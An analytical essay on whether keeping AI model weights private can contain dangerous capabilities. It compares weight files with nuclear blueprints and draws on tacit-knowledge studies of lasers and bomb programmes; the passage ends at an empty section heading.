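# Whether withholding model weights can contain dangerous AI capabilities

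## The claim that keeping weights private contains a capability

AI developers disagree over whether outsiders should be able to have their own copy of a model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models on servers they control, and customers use them through a website, an app or an API. Several Chinese companies, including Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, publish models that anyone can download. Developers have a business reason to keep a model private, but there is also a safety argument. Some models can now do things that would be dangerous if everyone could do them. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser (Thinking Machines Lab, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, 2026). The argument is that keeping such a model private keeps others from gaining its abilities. Whether it does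 depends on how else they could get them.

### Weights, and what the host of a model can do

The weights that a developer keeps private are a file of numbers. A language model is a very long calculation that takes in text and predicts what comes next, and the weights are numbers used in that calculation. To set them, a training program runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, has 1.5 billion weights. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published in August 2026, has 753.3 billion, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

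The weights and the code that carries out the calculation are enough to run the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed-weight model keeps them private. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that open-weight models are less open than open-source ones, because most open-weight releases leave out the training data and much of the code. Users can therefore run and alter the model but cannot recreate it from scratch.

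The file is very expensive to make and almost free to copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science on AI risks, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Whoever downloads the result pays for storage and bandwidth. By 2 September 2026 users had downloaded the full GLM-5.3 94,403 times and a smaller version 441,348 times, by noze's count. (Running a model of the larger size is another matter, and takes hardware that few individuals own.)

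A developer can also offer hosted access, in which the weights stay on its own or a partner's servers and users send requests to them. Toh and Jain (2026) write in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the host can then monitor use, limit its rate, spot unusual activity, investigate abuse, cut off a user, update the safeguards, and discontinue the model. Safeguards here means measures against misuse, such as filters, account bans, and training a model to refuse certain requests. Anthropic's automated systems, for example, screen queries for signs of hacking or work on biological weapons, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*.

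Anthropic had to use the last of these controls in June 2026. According to a company statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it complied by switching both off for every customer. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide two weeks later (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

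No one could have done this to an open-weight model. Sites such as Hugging Face, where developers post their weights, can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts that as a real obstacle for casual users. But copies already downloaded keep working, and determined people can find them. A repaired version reaches only those who choose to install it. Users can also retrain their copy until it stops refusing harmful requests. Licence terms help little. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

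*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai co-wrote, describes open release as irreversible. A developer that keeps its weights private can still publish them later, so even a company that intends to publish has a reason to wait.

### Degrees of withholding

A capability can spread beyond a closed-weight model by three routes. Someone can steal or leak the weights. Someone can ask the model many questions and train a second model on the answers (distillation). Or another developer can reach the same capability through its own training, without the original weights (replication). How many of these routes stay open depends on how tightly the original developer controls the model.

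| Degree | Who can use the model | Routes of spread left open |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone, on their own machines | Plain copying, which makes the others unnecessary |
| General hosted access | Anyone who signs up | Theft or leak, distillation, replication |
| Access for selected organisations | Vetted customers or partners | Theft or leak, distillation by those with access, replication |
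| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | Theft or leak, replication |

Distillation trains a new model on an existing model's answers, so outsiders can distil only a model they can query. Withdrawing their access prevents this. It doesn't stop a spy or an aggrieved employee from reaching the server that holds the weights, or a rival from training its own model.

Models move between these degrees. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026), then published the weights after two weeks of evaluation with them (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, 2026). In September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1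 Astra over security concerns (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026).

Model weights sometimes become public before the developer intends. Stability AI opened a hosted version of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days into the hosted stage (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*).

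### From GPT-2 to structured access

Withholding a model to protect the public is a fairly new idea in AI research. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with people in the field, describes the older custom of publishing code and trained models alongside papers so that colleagues could check and extend the work. Researchers released models as scientific results and did not treat them as potentially dangerous.

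OpenAI departed from that custom in February 2019. It had trained GPT-2 in four sizes, but it published only the smallest and withheld the other three, the dataset and the training code. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said people might use the larger versions to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce abuse and spam. It conceded that some researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped only to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to talk. It released the larger versions in May, August and November, a procedure it called staged release.

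In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe what OpenAI did during the nine months. Four universities and institutes studied the larger versions, some under a legal agreement that gave them the model itself. A group at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text on a ten-point scale. The three largest versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, and the small final increase made OpenAI more inclined to publish. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the largest version's output, but judged the detector too unreliable to use alone.

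OpenAI found no strong evidence that GPT-2 had been misused. This is weak support for withholding the full model, because the smaller versions had been public for months and OpenAI had found little misuse of those either. By then outsiders had rebuilt GPT-2 themselves, and Solaiman and colleagues accepted that keeping the weights private could no longer stop a motivated actor.

When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it did not publish the weights and instead offered hosted access to approved users, partly for commercial reasons. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) turned that practice into a general proposal. Shevlane argues that a trained model is both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use, and that a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information.

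Publishing only selected information works badly by comparison, because no amount of it allows the good uses while blocking the bad ones. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the final piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who found a substitute for the code online could use the chatbot without restriction, and the rest could not use it at all. People also share published information, and the publisher cannot take it back.

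Structured access needs one set of controls on who may use the model and for what, and a second set that stops users from altering the model or making their own version without the first set. OpenAI's release of GPT-2 does not qualify as structured access, because the company only chose which files to hand out. Shevlane already counted training on a model's outputs as a threat, and suggested query quotas to limit it.

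### Four senses of containment

Containing a capability means keeping it from some or all actors. People who say that withholding weights does this can mean any of four things.

The strongest version of the claim is that no one outside the developer will ever get the capability, from this model or any other. Withholding one model permanently does not guarantee this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives Google's Flamingo as an example of a model that outsiders could never use. Flamingo answered questions about pictures, which ordinary chatbots now do too.

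Delay means that outsiders get the capability, but later than if the developer had published at once. For the largest GPT-2 model, the delay was at most nine months, and shorter to the extent that outsiders' copies were as good as the original.

Exclusion means that specified actors lack a capability that others have, either temporarily or permanently. Customer-by-customer approval of GPT-5.6 is meant to achieve this.

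A capability is forgotten when no one has it any longer, including its original developer, so anyone who wants it must invent it again. Some sociologists of science argue that nuclear weapons could be forgotten, because much of the skill needed to make them would be lost when the people who have it die.

Staged release is meant to delay the spread of a capability, and vetting customers is meant to exclude some users. Arguments about withholding go wrong when they treat evidence for one of the four senses of containment as evidence for another. For example, if a capability took a year to spread, it was delayed by at most a year and was not contained in the first sense.

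### What withholding costs

Every month of delay also keeps the model from people who would have used it well. A hospital or a law firm can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending confidential records to another company. Researchers who study how a model works inside often need the weights, which hosted access seldom gives them. Tse and colleagues list both benefits, and add that people can adapt open-weight models to languages that large developers neglect and that defenders can use them on their own networks. Their co-author Z.ai is known for its open-weight models and has an interest in promoting these benefits, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists much the same ones.

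Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026).

Dependence is harder to quantify. In *Media Monitor*, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, says the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power. The June shutdown illustrates her concern. Customers around the world lost access to Fable 5 for two weeks because of an order they had no part in, and the same control that makes hosting safer made this possible. A company running its own copy of an open-weight model would have kept its access.

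Shevlane replies to the worry about power that publishing a model leaves each user free to do as they like with it but gives no one a say in what the others do. The gains may also go mostly to those who already have money, data and legal authority. He would rather have governments or independent bodies set the rules of access. That is a fair answer on the distribution of power, and hosted tools for outside researchers could recover part of what science loses. But his proposal does little to solve the problem of the hospital's records, or to help the customer whose supplier stops providing the service.

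How much these costs matter depends on the model. For a model too weak to be dangerous, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk. The current dispute is limited to frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time. In July 2026, Nvidia organised a statement supporting open models, which 77 organisations signed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that his company had never advocated a ban on open weights, as Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* reported.

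### The argument in five premises

For those models, the case for withholding runs as follows.

1. The dangerous capability depends on the weights. People without them cannot get the same results from public information, weaker models or better scaffolding, meaning the software, tools and instructions around a model that let it carry out long tasks.
2. The developer can keep the weights from leaks and theft.
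3. The answers a model gives are not enough to rebuild the capability.
4. No one who would release it widely will soon build an equivalent.
5. Someone puts the time gained to use.

If all five hold, withholding the weights keeps the capability out of general circulation for long enough to reduce the harm it does.

The first four premises must all hold, because a single open route is enough for the capability to spread. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding for a year, independently of the others, all four would hold with a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. They are probably not independent, since a rich and determined state may be good at both theft and training its own models. For a model that its developer uses only internally, the third premise holds trivially, which leaves the other three to establish.

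The word "soon" in the fourth premise makes this an argument for delay. An argument for permanent denial would need "ever" instead, which is a much stronger assumption. Exclusion requires less in one respect, because a rival can build an equivalent model without harming the policy as long as it keeps the model from the same people. But a single developer willing to publish makes the others' caution ineffective, and Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely release a model that another considers too dangerous to release.

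The fifth premise is that a delay brings a benefit. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 survey, summarizes OpenAI's hope that delaying GPT-2 would allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. With models that find software flaws, the task is more specific, because defenders must repair the flaws before attackers have the same tool. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it also opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The premise depends on how many of these the projects' maintainers could fix in two weeks. Thinking Machines Lab observes that defenders learn by working with capable models, but whatever the schedule, widening access to help them also increases the number of people who could misuse the model.

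## Tacit knowledge and the argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented

The argument that nuclear weapons could be forgotten rests on a distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is what people can write down, store and pass on without meeting, such as a formula, a blueprint or a computer file. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that nobody has fully written down, and perhaps nobody could. People get it through practice or by working beside someone who has it. If building a nuclear weapon takes a lot of tacit knowledge, a stolen blueprint is less useful than it seems, and the ability to build the weapon can be lost. States have tried for eighty years to keep this capability from one another, and that record can be used to test the idea.

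### Skills that nobody can put into words

Michael Polanyi (1962), a chemist who turned to philosophy, argued in *Tacit Knowing* that people know things they cannot tell. A cyclist can keep her balance without knowing how she does it, even if she believes a completely wrong explanation. A teacher can describe some of the movements, but the pupil still has to work out for herself how to put them together. Polanyi thought the same held in science and medicine. A student can memorise the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but she cannot use that knowledge until she has practised at the bedside.

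Recognising a person is also a skill of this kind. Polanyi's example was Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed the design of the American atomic bomb to the Soviet Union. Fuchs hesitated when investigators showed him photographs of Harry Gold, his suspected accomplice, and recognised Gold only when he saw a film of him walking.

Tacit knowledge can become explicit. Polanyi accepted that researchers can study a skilled performance and identify some of the movements in it, though he thought such studies always left something out. He also had a political reason to stress what they left out. Michael Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 essay in the CIA's journal, explains that Polanyi feared state planning of science. Officials cannot manage science if only working scientists have the knowledge it depends on. Polanyi's motive doesn't make him wrong, but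 it is a reason to separate the claim that people have not written a skill down from the much stronger claim that they never could.

Researchers can't observe tacit knowledge directly, so they infer it when experts can't state the rules they follow, or when people try to copy something from documents alone and fail. Both failures can have other causes. An expert may never have tried to spell out the rules, or may keep them private to remain irreplaceable. People working from documents may fail because whoever wrote them deliberately left something out.

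### The laser builders

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied how laboratories copied a new gas laser, the TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated the laser in 1968 and kept it secret until announcing it in 1970. The device was small and cost perhaps £500 to £2,000. Someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. Collins interviewed people at all seven, then at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come.

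Nobody Collins spoke to had got a laser working from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, by visiting it, telephoning it or hiring someone who had worked there. Even then, the first attempt often failed. One group, which Collins heard of later, built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run and gave up.

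Some of the knowledge missing from the articles was explicit, and scientists deliberately withheld it. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove you have done something but never enough to let anyone else do it. Scientists let visitors look around and answered their questions, but did not volunteer what the visitors hadn't thought to ask.

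Secrecy can't explain all of it, because the builders themselves did not know which features mattered. One laboratory gave others the impression that they had to machine a certain pair of parts very precisely, which one group found impossibly difficult. Another group filed the parts roughly to shape, an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. The struggling group could not have learned from any document that such precision was unnecessary, because the people who would have written it didn't know either.

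Collins allowed that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without contact with those who had built one, or even without reading about it. He noted that one British and one French laboratory had been no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version. His study is good evidence that copying from written accounts is hard, but much weaker evidence that a competent rival can't succeed independently.

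### From lasers to bombs

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied this thinking to nuclear weapons in a 1995 paper, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996). They argued against the common view that nobody can uninvent the bomb. They agreed that this view would be right if explicit knowledge were enough to build one, because half a century of publication had put much of that knowledge in the public domain for good.

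The argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented starts from the premise that designing and making a bomb takes skill that is not in the documents. People pass this skill on by working together, and lose it if they don't practise. If everyone stopped designing and making bombs for long enough, say two generations, the last people with the skill would die without having taught it to anyone. Anyone who wanted a bomb after that could not simply copy one from the surviving blueprints and hardware. They would have to reinvent it, and there is no reason in principle to expect that to be easier than inventing it was.

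The conclusion depends on such a long break, and MacKenzie and Spinardi did not discuss whether one was likely or desirable. Uninvention means that getting the weapon back would be slow and expensive, not that it would be impossible.

Most of the paper defends the premise about skill, beginning with the wartime project at Los Alamos. By 1943 the basic physics was largely understood, and some physicists thought the rest would be easy. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised his friend Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory, because he thought the bomb would be obvious once there was enough plutonium. The first plan for Los Alamos provided for 18 scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff had grown to about 3,000. Most of the unexpected work was practical engineering.

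That is a striking underestimate, but it shows only that knowing the physics was not enough. MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that the missing knowledge could have been explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy. They thought the history pointed to tacit skill, but admitted that historians had not been looking for the difference between tacit and explicit knowledge.

### What the designers said

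MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories, keeping to unclassified matters. By the late 1980s, designers relied on computer programs of between 100,000 and a million lines. They said that even the best programs left out major pieces of physics, and that a prediction within 25 per cent of the measured explosive yield was pretty good. Designers used their judgement to make up for these shortcomings. One had tried to put all of this knowledge into a classified textbook but found that he couldn't, because it was "too dynamic".

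A new designer with a suitable physics background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee thought the whole country had about fifty good designers. Manufacturing depended on judgement too. Components picked up small nicks and scratches, and because no specification covered every case, the factories asked the designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, to decide which mattered. Livermore dealt with 150 to 200 such requests a month for each type of weapon.

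A ban on nuclear testing was under discussion, and designers who wanted to go on testing had a motive to say that calculations could not replace experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi replied that the minority who supported a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. This is a decent answer to the charge of self-interest, but not to the objection that most of the interviewees had only ever worked on highly refined weapons with small margins for error. Simpler and bulkier designs tolerate more error and may need less tacit judgement.

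The interviews also bear on the claim that skill decays. The United States voluntarily stopped testing for about three years from 1958. Retired staff recalled that, as experienced colleagues left, those who remained trusted their calculations more and more. After testing resumed, an underground test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on many of their weapons. This misplaced confidence had built up in only three years, even though the laboratories had kept working throughout. No country has stopped this work for two generations, so there is no direct evidence for the full claim.

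### The record of national programmes

In the five best-documented nuclear weapons programmes, according to dates collected by MacKenzie and Spinardi, the countries that started later took longer than the first one. If documents were enough, they should have needed less time.

| Country | Start | First test | Years taken | Close contact with an earlier successful team | Tried to copy an earlier bomb |
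|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No evidence of it |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No evidence of it |

India took about ten years, from around 1964 to its test in 1974. These figures are hard to interpret because every country in the table also had to produce its own fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes, which was by far the larger job. The American reactor site at Hanford employed 45,000 construction workers at its peak, and the uranium plant at Oak Ridge used more electricity in a year than Canada generated during the whole war. Countries also differed in how much they spent and how urgently they worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore ruled out any conclusion of the form "it takes so many years to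 design a bomb".

Livermore's early failures are weak evidence of how hard it would have been to copy a proven design, because the laboratory deliberately set out to do something different from Los Alamos. It opened in 1952 with access to the national stock of fissile material and everything Los Alamos had written down, but few of its staff had designed a weapon before. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed embarrassingly, and it did not have a successful one until March 1955. The countries that started from much less all seem to have succeeded with their first test, which MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged as evidence against a strong version of their view.

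The hydrogen bomb fits the theory less well. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first thermonuclear test. The Soviet Union took four years, Britain five and China three. Only France took longer, at eight. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that tacit knowledge may matter mainly for the first step into nuclear weapons and much less for the next.

### What espionage gave the Soviet Union

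In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British mission at Los Alamos, gave Harry Gold a description and a detailed diagram of the bomb that the United States would drop on Nagasaki two months later. Fuchs was one of four confirmed spies at Los Alamos, according to the laboratory's magazine *The Vault* (2020). Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, received the material later that year. His team was already working on its own design but decided that copying the American one was safer. Nobody from the American project ever joined them, which makes this perhaps the best historical test of what documents can do without people.

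The Soviet copy of the American bomb took slightly longer to develop than the original. Officials questioned Khariton's request for 70 people, but he eventually needed many times that number. The scientists knew too little about mass production, so in 1948 the project brought in a senior mechanical engineer as Khariton's deputy. Khariton later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, because the Soviet team still had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

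He had an obvious interest in crediting his own people, and the spying could have been very valuable even if his account is accurate. Fuchs's papers, together with a history of the project that the US government published in 1945, gave the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had. Without espionage, the Soviet project might have taken six years instead of four, but there is no such project to compare it with. The case does show that the remaining work was not easy even with the plans.

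Britain had some of the documents, and more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. When the Americans ended the collaboration in 1946, British scientists compiled a manual from memory. Fuchs was especially helpful, partly because he had studied everything so carefully while spying for the Soviet Union. The British hoped to reproduce the American bomb without repeating the laborious work behind it. In 1944 planners had imagined an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, covering reactors as well as weapons, but by 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, of whom more than 1,000 worked on the weapon. The British knew what the finished bomb was like but often did not know how the Americans had made its parts. They also changed the design for safety reasons.

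Britain had experienced people and the Soviet Union did not, yet Britain took a year longer, which is hard to explain if personal contact is decisive. MacKenzie and Spinardi blamed scarcer resources and other government bodies that were slow to release skilled staff, whereas Stalin gave his project enormous priority. Their explanation is probably right, but it also implies that a determined state with enough resources can make up for having no personal contact.

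Pakistan may be the most informative case, if the reports about it are true. US officials say that China gave Pakistan the complete design of a bomb that China had already tested. Pakistan still took several years to master a crucial part of the design, and one official remarked that having a recipe "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Dennis also cites press reports that China supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, but he thinks the gift made little difference to Pakistan's speed. Once Pakistan had the design and the material, it mainly lacked the ability to build the bomb. But the evidence comes from news reports and unnamed officials, and nobody outside Pakistan knows how hard it was trying at any given time.

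### Designing on paper

The Nth Country Experiment is evidence against the uninvention argument. In the 1960s, Livermore asked a few young physicists who had never worked on weapons to design a bomb using only unclassified information, and they produced a design that the laboratory judged credible. MacKenzie and Spinardi mention similar reports of undergraduates drafting roughly feasible designs from public documents.

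These cases count against the view that weapon design can only be learned from an experienced designer. They don't show that documents are enough to make a weapon, because nobody built anything. Nearly all the difficulties in the Soviet, British and Chinese programmes arose in making the weapons. The Livermore recruits were also trained physicists, who already had years of tacit knowledge from laboratories and seminars. They had no experience with weapons, but turned out not to need it to produce a design on paper.

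### Fogbank, a recipe without a cook

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American warheads. In the early 1990s the government stopped making it and dismantled the plant, and many of the people who had set up production retired. When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the US stockpile, wanted more for refurbished warheads, it ran into difficulties. *How the US forgot how to make Trident missiles* (Edwards, 2009) reported a delay of at least a year and a cost of $69 million.

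Congress's auditors said that the NNSA had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank because it had kept few records and almost all the experts had left. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA said it had never lost the recipe, but conceded that the departure of experienced staff had made it harder to rebuild production from scratch.

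The two accounts are more similar than they seem. A theory of tacit knowledge predicts that an organisation can have the recipe and still be unable to make the product. This one lost the ability in well under twenty years, even though the same government was in charge throughout and many of the former staff were presumably still alive.

By spring 2008 the NNSA was producing Fogbank again, and it described the new material as at least as good as the old. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* said that restoring production had needed only some emphasis, and that officials had used the episode to argue for designing new warheads. The group campaigns for disarmament, so it had its own reasons to say this, but the quick recovery supports its view. The NNSA had also paid for a substitute material in case the effort failed. Someone who wants a working warhead doesn't have to recover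 the original skill if something else does the same job, so reinvention is easier than faithful reconstruction.

### Was skill ever the main barrier?

Many people who work on nuclear proliferation would say that the cost of making fissile material, more than any lack of skill, has always held countries back. Wigner held this view in 1943, and controls on uranium and plutonium are still the core of efforts to stop the spread of the bomb. In the 1970s Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, went further and argued that a small group that had obtained the material could make a crude weapon with public knowledge and ordinary equipment. Teller called this a myth. Taylor himself later put his name to a more cautious analysis, according to which such a group would need specialists from several fields with hands-on experience and would still face serious problems. Nobody is known to have tried,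 so the question is open, and MacKenzie and Spinardi said they could not rule out a low-skill route.

Both sides can cite Iraq. Its nuclear programme ran from the mid-1970s until the Gulf War of 1991, with plenty of money and computing power. Iraq searched the open literature thoroughly and bought much of the specialised equipment that earlier programmes had been forced to build, but it never produced a bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi saw this as evidence that money and equipment cannot replace tacit knowledge, and cited the judgement that Iraq's greatest weakness was its lack of skilled people. But Israel had bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, and Iraq never enriched enough uranium for a weapon either. Dennis adds that Iraq was relying on a 1940s enrichment method that could not have supported a large arsenal.

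The two explanations overlap, because making fissile material also takes skill. Iraq's shortage of skilled people held back its uranium production as well as its weapon design. The objection still somewhat weakens the argument for uninvention. If the main obstacle is building a large industrial plant, a country that keeps such a plant for civilian reasons has kept most of what it needs, even if no one there remembers how to design a bomb.

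MacKenzie and Spinardi anticipated part of this. They noted that nuclear power stations and some conventional military work train people in many of the relevant skills, and that everyone now knows the bomb is possible. Until 1945 the German and Soviet governments had doubted that it was feasible enough to be worth the expense. Hiroshima removed that doubt, and a team works differently on a problem when it knows a solution exists. Designers would still know a bomb was possible even if they lost the tacit knowledge needed to build one.

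### Does the knowledge vanish or change?

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist, raised a different objection in 2007. He argued that knowledge of nuclear weapons is spread over many specialties and would not die with fifty designers. In his view, when one way of working ends, others develop around whatever work continues, so the knowledge changes form instead of vanishing.

The history of laboratory equipment supports him. Dennis describes how physicists in the 1930s who wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, needed someone who had built one at Berkeley, because the Berkeley group's published papers were not enough. Today a company can buy an accelerator. The manufacturer has built much of the old skill into the machine, and the user needs only the different, smaller skill of operating it.

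The United States had stopped testing by the time MacKenzie and Spinardi published, and in 1993 senior designers at Los Alamos worried that judgement would decline without tests. Some suggested that the country consider giving up its ability to design weapons altogether, but it didn't. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes using the detailed production records of a closed plant, Rocky Flats, to guide its present work, and a new AI tool that lets cleared staff search more than two million documents. In September 2025 the laboratory carried out a type of plutonium experiment it had last done in 2007. Its managers still don't think records are enough, so they also use mentoring to pass on lessons that can't be found in manuals.

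Sims's point means that a capability spread over many people is unlikely to be lost completely as long as some of the work goes on. But it is still easy to damage, and it may not be there when someone wants it. If making a weapon takes dozens of specialties, losing any one of them can halt production, as happened with Fogbank. Knowledge that has changed form may also not be as good. A designer who has only worked with simulations has a skill, but it is hard to tell without a nuclear test whether it is the right one.

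Dennis takes both skill and industry seriously, and his conclusion is more modest than uninvention. He calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower", because a programme without it will probably fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop. He argues that a state will be difficult to stop if it has the resources, the time and a civilian nuclear programme, and makes the bomb a priority, and he gives North Korea as the example. The delay allows time for diplomacy and economic pressure. Because tacit knowledge matters, Dennis also recommends watching people as closely as equipment. He cites reports that Iran brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist, and doubts that anyone in Libya could have used the complete bomb-making system that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan promised to sell it.

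The evidence is strongest that plans alone leave years of work to do. The Soviet, British and Pakistani cases all suggest this, and none of them suggests that the work is impossible. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves compared the difficulty to friction, which slows things down. In a world with good inspections, the extra time might allow others to detect a secret programme before it succeeded.

### What uninvention would take

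The know-how can disappear only if the practice stops everywhere, since a single country that goes on building weapons keeps the skill and can teach it to others. A halt to testing is far from enough when design studies, maintenance and smaller experiments continue.

The people who have the skill must also train no successors. The skill survives the retirement of experienced designers if each has spent ten years working beside a younger one. This condition takes the longest to meet, which is why MacKenzie and Spinardi spoke of two generations, and why bringing the old designers back in the meantime would easily undo it. Neighbouring trades matter too, because nuclear engineers would still learn part of the craft even if there were no weapons laboratories.

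Finally, the surviving artefacts and documents must not be enough for a newcomer to work from. Fogbank met this condition until the NNSA put money and people into the problem. How long it would hold for a whole weapon depends on the quality of the records, how much skill has passed into machines that anyone can buy, and how good the newcomers are at filling the gaps. Governments that wanted it to last would have to destroy what artefacts and documents they could and guard the rest. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside its materials, its institutions and the meaning states attach to having the bomb.

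## What a copied or leaked weight file gives its holder

Even with stolen plans, Soviet scientists needed about four years to build an atomic bomb. Someone who copied a frontier model's weights would have far less left to do, because the file is the finished product. The case for withholding weights assumes that people can't get the dangerous capability without them and that the developer can keep them safe. How much work remains after a copy is made affects both assumptions.

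### Making a model, running it and using it well

Getting results from a language model takes three kinds of know-how. Making a model means designing it, gathering and cleaning the training data, and keeping thousands of chips working on it for months. Running a finished model means loading its weights onto suitable chips and sending it requests, and free software exists for this. Using it well means giving it good instructions and the right tools, and knowing enough about the task to notice when an answer is wrong.

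Much of the tacit knowledge concerns how models are made. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, examined how developers could protect their methods. It found those methods scattered through code, internal documents, conversations and researchers' minds.

Someone who has the weight file can use the model without any of this. The file is explicit knowledge in the sense that people can store it and send it to strangers. But even the engineers who trained the model can't turn the skill in its numbers into instructions that a person could follow.

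A copy of a trained model does whatever the original did, so nobody has to learn the skill again. This undermines the comparison with nuclear weapons. The argument that they could be uninvented depends on the assumption that skills people can't put into words, such as riding a bicycle in Polanyi's example, stay with the people who have them, and that assumption fails for a trained model. The nearest precedent is the ready-made particle accelerator, but its manufacturer has to build each one, while anyone with a weight file can copy it.

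### A bomb, a blueprint and a weight file

A thief who stole a nuclear bomb could use it once, and making a second would still take fissile material and a weapons programme. A blueprint is easy to copy but, as Pakistan reportedly found, of little use without people who can build from it.

In AI, the equivalent of a blueprint is a training recipe, the methods a developer used to make its model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen recipe is useful only to someone with enough compute, data and engineering talent to carry it out. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole this method before it was published would have had no model to use, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards.

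| | Stolen bomb | Stolen blueprint or training recipe | Copied weight file |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the thief must add | A way to deliver it | Materials or compute, and skilled builders | Chips and ordinary engineering |
| Number of uses | One | As many as the thief can build | Unlimited |
| Cost of another copy | A weapons programme | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Help with making the next generation | Some, from taking it apart | A great deal | Some |
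| Whether the owner would notice | Almost certainly | Perhaps not | Perhaps not |

A weight file is therefore ready to use, like a bomb, and easy to copy, like a blueprint. But its holder learns little from it about making a better model, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them. They cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Someone with only the file doesn't benefit from such progress, so this limitation matters more as time passes.

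Model weights are easier to guard than training methods because a file of a terabyte or more can be kept on a few closely watched servers, while an important idea can leak in a conversation. This is fortunate for developers, since a thief could use stolen weights sooner than stolen methods.

### What the holder still lacks

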